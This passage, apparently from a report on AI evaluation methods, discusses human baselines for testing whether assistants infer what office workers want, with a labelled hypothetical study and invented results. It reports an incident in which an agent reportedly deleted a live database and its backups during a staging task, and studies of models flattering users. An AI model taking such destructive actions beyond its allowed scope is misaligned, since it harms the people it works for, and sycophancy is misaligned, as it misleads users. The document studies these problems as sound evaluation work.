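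*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include such a group. Its 1,500 participants made choices in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. The model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's initial leaning. Yet chatting with the model moved people away from that leaning on average, apparently because it also gave them useful information. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this effect. Economic choices may differ from quarrels with friends, so both studies can be right. A human baseline shows how unusual a model's behaviour is, but researchers need an experiment on users to find out how that behaviour affects them.

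### Ambiguous, misread or disregarded

As with the open window, a bad outcome alone doesn't show whether an assistant misread Priya's request or disregarded it, and the request may have been ambiguous. Giving a group of people the same request helps distinguish these possibilities, especially if researchers also ask the assistant what it thinks Priya wants.

| Most people identify the wish | The assistant states it correctly | The assistant acts on it | Likeliest explanation |
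|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The request was ambiguous |
| Yes | No | No | The assistant misread it |
| Yes | Yes | No | The assistant disregarded the wish or couldn't carry it out |

The people in a human baseline need the same information and tools as the assistant, and they should carry out the task as well as describe it. Ji and colleagues mention a 2026 incident at PocketOS, in which an agent working on a task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing, reportedly deleted the company's live database and its backups. The instruction had not explicitly confined the agent to the test copy. If several engineers given the same instruction and access also changed the live system, the instruction would be largely to blame. If none did, researchers would next need to find out whether the agent had misunderstood its limits or ignored them.

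This method has weaknesses. Asking an assistant what Priya wants may make it consider a question it would otherwise have skipped, so its answer may not reflect the interpretation it acted on. Researchers can test for this by asking in only half of the runs and checking whether the assistant acts differently. Human errors are also hard to interpret, since crowdworkers may misread office shorthand that Priya's colleagues would understand. An assistant that correctly states what Priya wants but fails to do it may just lack a tool, which researchers can check by giving it a fully explicit instruction.

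Some sycophancy may also come from misreading what users want. *Social Priors* (2026) asked models what they assumed about the users behind 300 requests for advice. For 27% of the requests, the original model said it assumed, among other things, that the user was seeking validation. Its beliefs about what users wanted also correlated modestly (0.31) with how validating its replies were. The paper builds on work by Cheng's group, which found a stronger correlation (0.62) on a related measure and changed how sycophantic a model was by altering its internal representation of such assumptions.

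A model might flatter people because it thinks they want comfort when they want advice. To check, researchers could ask the advice-seekers what they wanted and ask human readers to guess. If 5% wanted validation and most readers could identify them, a model that assumed 27% wanted it would be misreading people. A model that recognized someone wanted a frank opinion but praised them anyway would be disregarding what they wanted.

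### When human level is the wrong standard

All of these comparisons depend on human performance being a useful standard. For decisions that could do serious harm, a critic can reasonably object that the error rate itself matters more than how it compares with the human rate. A firm wouldn't let an agent run a live database just because it deletes the wrong one no more often than a tired contractor does. It also doesn't need a human score to decide that the agents Ji and colleagues tested shouldn't act unsupervised on vague instructions.

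Yudkowsky's concern is also about an absolute standard. Barnett quotes him as saying that current techniques are not on course to produce even an AI that reliably refrains from killing everyone. Knowing that an AI is as safe as an average person would be little comfort here, because no average person has the power to kill everyone.

Scale strengthens the objection. Suppose a colleague handles 500 file requests a year and gets 2% wrong, while an assistant handles 50,000 and gets 1% wrong. The assistant has half the error rate but makes 500 mistakes a year, while the colleague makes ten. Human supervisors may not catch them. Ji and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve 93% of the actions for which it asks permission. Most of those actions may be fine, but people who approve nearly everything can easily approve a bad one out of habit.

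The case for a relative standard is that somebody has to do the work. If people would otherwise handle all 50,000 requests at the same 2% error rate, they would make 1,000 mistakes, so the firm would be worse off if it rejected the assistant for making 500. The argument is weaker if the assistant's mistakes do more damage or if the extra requests exist only because the assistant is cheap.

Showing that an assistant meets an absolute standard also takes a lot of evidence. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* independent trials is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when *n* is about $3/p$. To show with 95% confidence that an assistant deletes the wrong files less than once in 1,000 requests, a firm would need about 3,000 requests without a wrong deletion. To show that it does so less than once in 100,000, the firm would need about 300,000. Those requests would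 also have to resemble the ones the assistant will get at work.

For high-stakes delegation, the firm should first set a maximum rate of serious errors, then use the human baseline to choose among the options that meet it. The baseline can also show whether that limit is achievable. Because guesses from Priya's words alone can be correct at most 71% of the time, neither a colleague nor an assistant can keep mistakes below 1% without getting more information or asking her a question.

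## A worked design for a trustworthy baseline

The study in this section is hypothetical, and all of its numbers, including the results, are fictional. It tests the claim that an AI assistant is at least as good as a competent human colleague at inferring, from short written requests, what office workers want.

"Short" means under 50 words. A competent colleague is someone who has worked on the requester's team for at least a year, and the assistant has to match the average score of such colleagues. The researchers don't screen colleagues for skill at reading requests, because that would raise the average.

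### Collecting real requests

The researchers recruit 40 teams of six people from eight firms. Each firm has a shared desk that handles files, bookings and documents. When someone sends the desk a short request, a form sometimes pops up before anyone replies. The requester fills in the outcome they want, any others they would accept, and anything that must not happen. The form appears at random, so staff can't predict which requests they will have to explain and word those more carefully. Each person contributes five requests, for a total of 1,200.

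Requests to the desk suit the study because no teammate has already seen them. They may be more explicit than messages between friends, so the result applies only to requests of this kind.

A writer who has no other role in the study turns each request into a question with four possible outcomes. For "Clean up this folder", these might be deleting duplicates, sorting files into subfolders, archiving old files and renaming everything consistently. One outcome is what the requester wanted, and the others are plausible misreadings. Some misreadings come from an AI model other than the one being tested, because misreadings that came only from people would be especially likely to fool people. Before anyone takes the test, the requester marks every outcome they would have accepted and every outcome that would have done real harm.

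Two weeks later, the researchers show requesters 300 of their requests again and ask which outcome they had most wanted. Suppose 92% of the answers match the originals. If mistakes are random and equally common both times, each report is right about 96% of the time, since 0.96 × 0.96 is about 0.92. An assistant that always identified the true wish would then score about 96%, and a true gap of five points would be measured as about 4.7. This check misses requesters who give the same respectable but false reason twice.

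### Three groups of people

Each person's five requests go to their five teammates, one each, so every team member answers a set of five requests, one from each teammate. One trained assistant, one stranger and the AI assistant then answer each set.

| Group | Who they are | People | Sets each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | At least a year in the requester's team | 240 | 1 |
| Trained assistants | At least two years of paid administrative work, none of it at these firms | 60 | 4 |
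| Strangers | Crowdworkers who have had an office job | 120 | 2 |

The gap between colleagues and trained assistants gives a rough idea of how much it helps to know the requester and the firm. Nobody from the research team takes the test, as Cowley et al. advise.

Test-takers earn $20 an hour plus $1 for each correct answer. Requesters get a flat fee, because a bonus for being understood would encourage them to write more clearly than usual. To help detect chatbot use, a randomly chosen quarter of each group works under supervision on computers without AI tools. An ethics board reviews the plan, and requesters remove confidential details before anyone else sees their messages.

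### The same information and the same right to ask

For each request, everyone sees the message, the requester's first name and job, earlier messages in the thread, and the names of any files involved. Everyone also gets a one-page guide to the firm and ten solved examples. Colleagues' one advantage is what they already know about the requester, which the study includes by design.

Test-takers answer all five requests in a set and may then ask a question about one of them. The requester replies without knowing who asked, and the test-taker can then revise their answer to that request. Questions are limited to 20 words, which makes a chatbot's questions harder to recognize. Because all test-takers can ask one question per set, the researchers can compare their accuracy without deciding how many interruptions are worth one avoided mistake. Requesters answer an average of at most four questions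 each.

The AI assistant gets one attempt at each set, and the researchers clear its memory between sets. They also run it four more times, stopping before the question, to see how often its first answers change. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues for repeated runs like these because one model may always fail on the same tasks, which its users can learn to avoid, while another with the same accuracy fails unpredictably.

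### The pilot and the analysis plan

The researchers test the whole procedure on 100 requests from teams outside the main study. They check that people understand the instructions and measure how long a set takes. They also use these requests to develop the AI assistant's prompt, so that nobody tunes it on the main study's requests.

Some pilot readers see the options and the background but not the request. They might choose an acceptable outcome 40% of the time, compared with 80% for those who see the request. If too many correct answers are obvious without the request, the researchers rewrite the options. They don't drop requests just because readers find them difficult.

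The pilot also helps set the margin. By the medical rule of thumb, the margin should be at most 20 points, half of the 40-point advantage that people get from seeing the request. That is far too generous for office work, so the researchers ask the firms how much worse than a colleague an assistant could be and still be worth using. They settle on five points, or one extra misread request in 20.

If the assistant and a colleague differ on 25% of requests, with one right and the other wrong, the study needs about 620 independent requests, based on the earlier calculation. Requests from the same person or team are not independent, so the study needs 1.5 times as many, or about 930. The full 1,200 requests leave some room for error.

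Before the main test, the researchers publish the margin, the model version, the prompt and the rules for analysis. The rules include these:

- An unanswered request counts as wrong, whether a person skipped it or the AI assistant refused it.
- Nobody is excluded for a low score.
- The researchers analyze the data with and without people who they know used AI, and the assistant has to pass both times.
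- They compare the assistant with strangers first, then trained assistants, then colleagues, and stop claiming success at the first failure. Fixing this order keeps the risk of any false pass at 5%.

The analysis uses a mixed-effects model with terms for test-takers, requesters and requests. NIST, the US standards agency, applies this type of model to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks in AI 800-3. It distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own items from accuracy on similar items in general. A claim about office workers' requests requires an estimate of the second, which usually has a wider margin of error.

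### Invented results

| | First answers | Final answers | AI assistant's lead on final answers (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 62% | 71% | +10 points (+7 to +13) |
| Trained assistants | 71% | 80% | +1 point (−2 to +4) |
| Colleagues | 81% | 87% | −6 points (−9 to −3) |
| AI assistant | 76% | 81% | |

The AI assistant beats strangers and is at most two points or so worse than trained assistants, which is well within the margin. It fails against colleagues because the gap could be as large as nine points. The whole interval is below zero, so the study gives good evidence that the assistant is worse than colleagues, but it doesn't show whether the gap is larger than five points.

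The AI assistant's first answers scored five points higher than the trained assistants' did, but the trained assistants nearly caught up by asking better questions. The final scores alone don't show this. If the AI had picked requests to ask about at random, and every reply had corrected any misreading, its score would have risen by 4.8 points. It rose by five, so the AI apparently had little idea which requests it had misread.

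Supervised strangers scored 68% and unsupervised ones 72%. Chatbot use could explain the difference, but so could chance, since the margin of error is at least six points either way. If strangers did use chatbots, the AI assistant's real lead over them is larger than ten points. Supervision barely changed colleagues' scores. Copying from a chatbot about as good as the AI assistant would have lowered their scores towards 81%, so it can't explain why they scored higher than the assistant.

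The AI assistant chose a harmful outcome for 30 of the 1,200 requests, and colleagues did so for 12. The assistant's first answer changed at least once over its five runs on 14% of requests.

### What the company could claim

The strongest claim these results would justify is this:

> We tested the AI assistant on 1,200 short requests that staff at eight firms sent to a shared desk. It was allowed to ask one question for every five requests, and it identified an outcome the requester would accept 81% of the time. It was at most five points worse than trained human assistants who did not know the requester. The requester's own teammates did better than the AI, scoring 87%.

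The company could not say that the assistant "understands office requests at human level". The assistant scored two points above the three human groups' average of 79%, but that average depends on how many groups of outsiders the researchers chose to include, and the original claim was about colleagues.

The results also wouldn't support the claim that the AI assistant "can replace a firm's administrative staff". The trained human assistants in the study had never met the requesters, whereas a firm's own staff would know them and might score closer to 87%. The test covered only choosing an outcome, so it didn't measure whether the AI assistant could sort a folder without losing anything. The AI assistant also chose harmful outcomes more than twice as often as colleagues did.

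The results also don't show that the AI assistant is worse than colleagues at reasoning about people. Trained human assistants who had the same materials as the AI scored seven points below colleagues, so much of the colleagues' lead probably comes from knowing the requester. The researchers could test this by giving the AI three months of each requester's earlier messages and repeating the comparison on new requests.

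### A cheaper version

The full study would take about 560 hours of participants' time, plus the researchers' time. A smaller study could use ten teams at one firm, 300 requests and no questions, with colleagues as the only human group. It would take about 75 hours. The researchers could supervise everyone, because there would be only 60 colleagues, all at the same firm.

| Saving | What the study can no longer show |
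|---|---|
| 300 requests instead of 1,200 | Whether the assistant is within five points of colleagues, since a study this size could reliably test only a margin of about nine |
| One firm instead of eight | Whether the result holds at other firms |
| No trained assistants or strangers | How much knowing the requester helps |
| No questions | Whether the assistant knows when to ask |

If the smaller study found the same six-point gap, its interval would run from about −12 to just under zero. The firm would learn that the assistant is probably worse than colleagues, but not whether the difference is trivial or serious.

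If the company kept the strangers and dropped the colleagues, it would report a ten-point win in this example but learn nothing about the claim it set out to test. This is the most tempting cut, because crowdworkers are easy to recruit and using them doesn't disrupt an office. Dropping the later check on requesters would do less harm, but it would save only a few hours, and nobody could then tell whether a score of 87% is close to the best possible.

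### What existing guidance covers

Three sets of guidelines are relevant to a study like this, but none was written for tests of intent. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has the most detailed criteria for human baselines. Besides the sample and the scores, it asks developers to report how much time people had, how long they typically spent on a question, what motivated them, and any signs that they weren't trying or had ignored instructions. Developers have to include all of this in their own report, even if somebody else ran the human test. They also have to state what evidence would have changed their conclusions, and whether they registered this in advance.

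The standard covers how well a study is reported, not how well it was done. One of its example passages describes 15 invented experts who score 62% on average, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. The passage discloses its results well, but the baseline is too imprecise to resolve a five-point margin. In a test of intent, a developer could also meet all the standard's criteria without reporting whether the people tested knew the requester or whether requesters gave the same answer twice. Nor would it have to give specifics on how it checked that people hadn't used AI.

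NIST AI 800-2 is more useful for the AI side of the comparison. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced this draft in January 2026 and describes its three parts, which cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. According to Princeton's comment, the draft asks evaluators to define their objectives, quantify uncertainty, consider publishing item-level results and qualify their claims. Princeton's researchers also want it to cover the severity of failures, since an average score counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as the same mistake, so requesters in the worked study mark harmful outcomes. The draft is about automated tests of models and doesn't cover recruiting people or finding out what a requester wanted.

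*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presented the document in July as the network's first such guidance. *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring, test its components separately, and check automated graders against human judgments. It briefly advises them to consider using human baselines, which should be "statistically robust". It doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results, which make up most of the work in a study of intent.

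Some of its advice also needs adapting. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of items to tune prompts and settings and keeping 20–30% for the final evaluation, though it calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tuning items matters more. If the worked study split its 1,300 requests this way, only 260 to 390 would count towards the result, far fewer than the roughly 930 needed for a five-point margin. When each item is a real request that somebody had to explain, most of the items should go to the final test.

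*STREAM (ChemBio)* directs readers to *Position*, a 2025 paper that argues human baselines need more rigour and transparency. *Position* offers a checklist for designing and reporting these baselines, and applies it to 115 published ones. More official guidance may follow. In November 2026, the US agency NIST opened its draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment. "SI" is the US government's term for AI, and uplift is how much access to AI improves people's performance, so uplift studies also depend on measuring people well.

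### What to report

A report on a human baseline for intent inference should include:

- the exact claim, with the reference group, the type of request and the margin
- where the requests came from, and how many the researchers removed and why
- when and how requesters recorded what they wanted, and how consistent they were later
- who took the test, how well they knew the requester, and how the researchers recruited and paid them
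- what people and the AI system could see, how long they had, and how many questions they asked
- how the researchers checked for AI use, and what they found
- the model version, prompt, settings and number of runs
- separate scores for each group, with intervals and the number of harmful errors
- the analysis plan, its date, and any later changes to it
- every individual answer, with personal details removed
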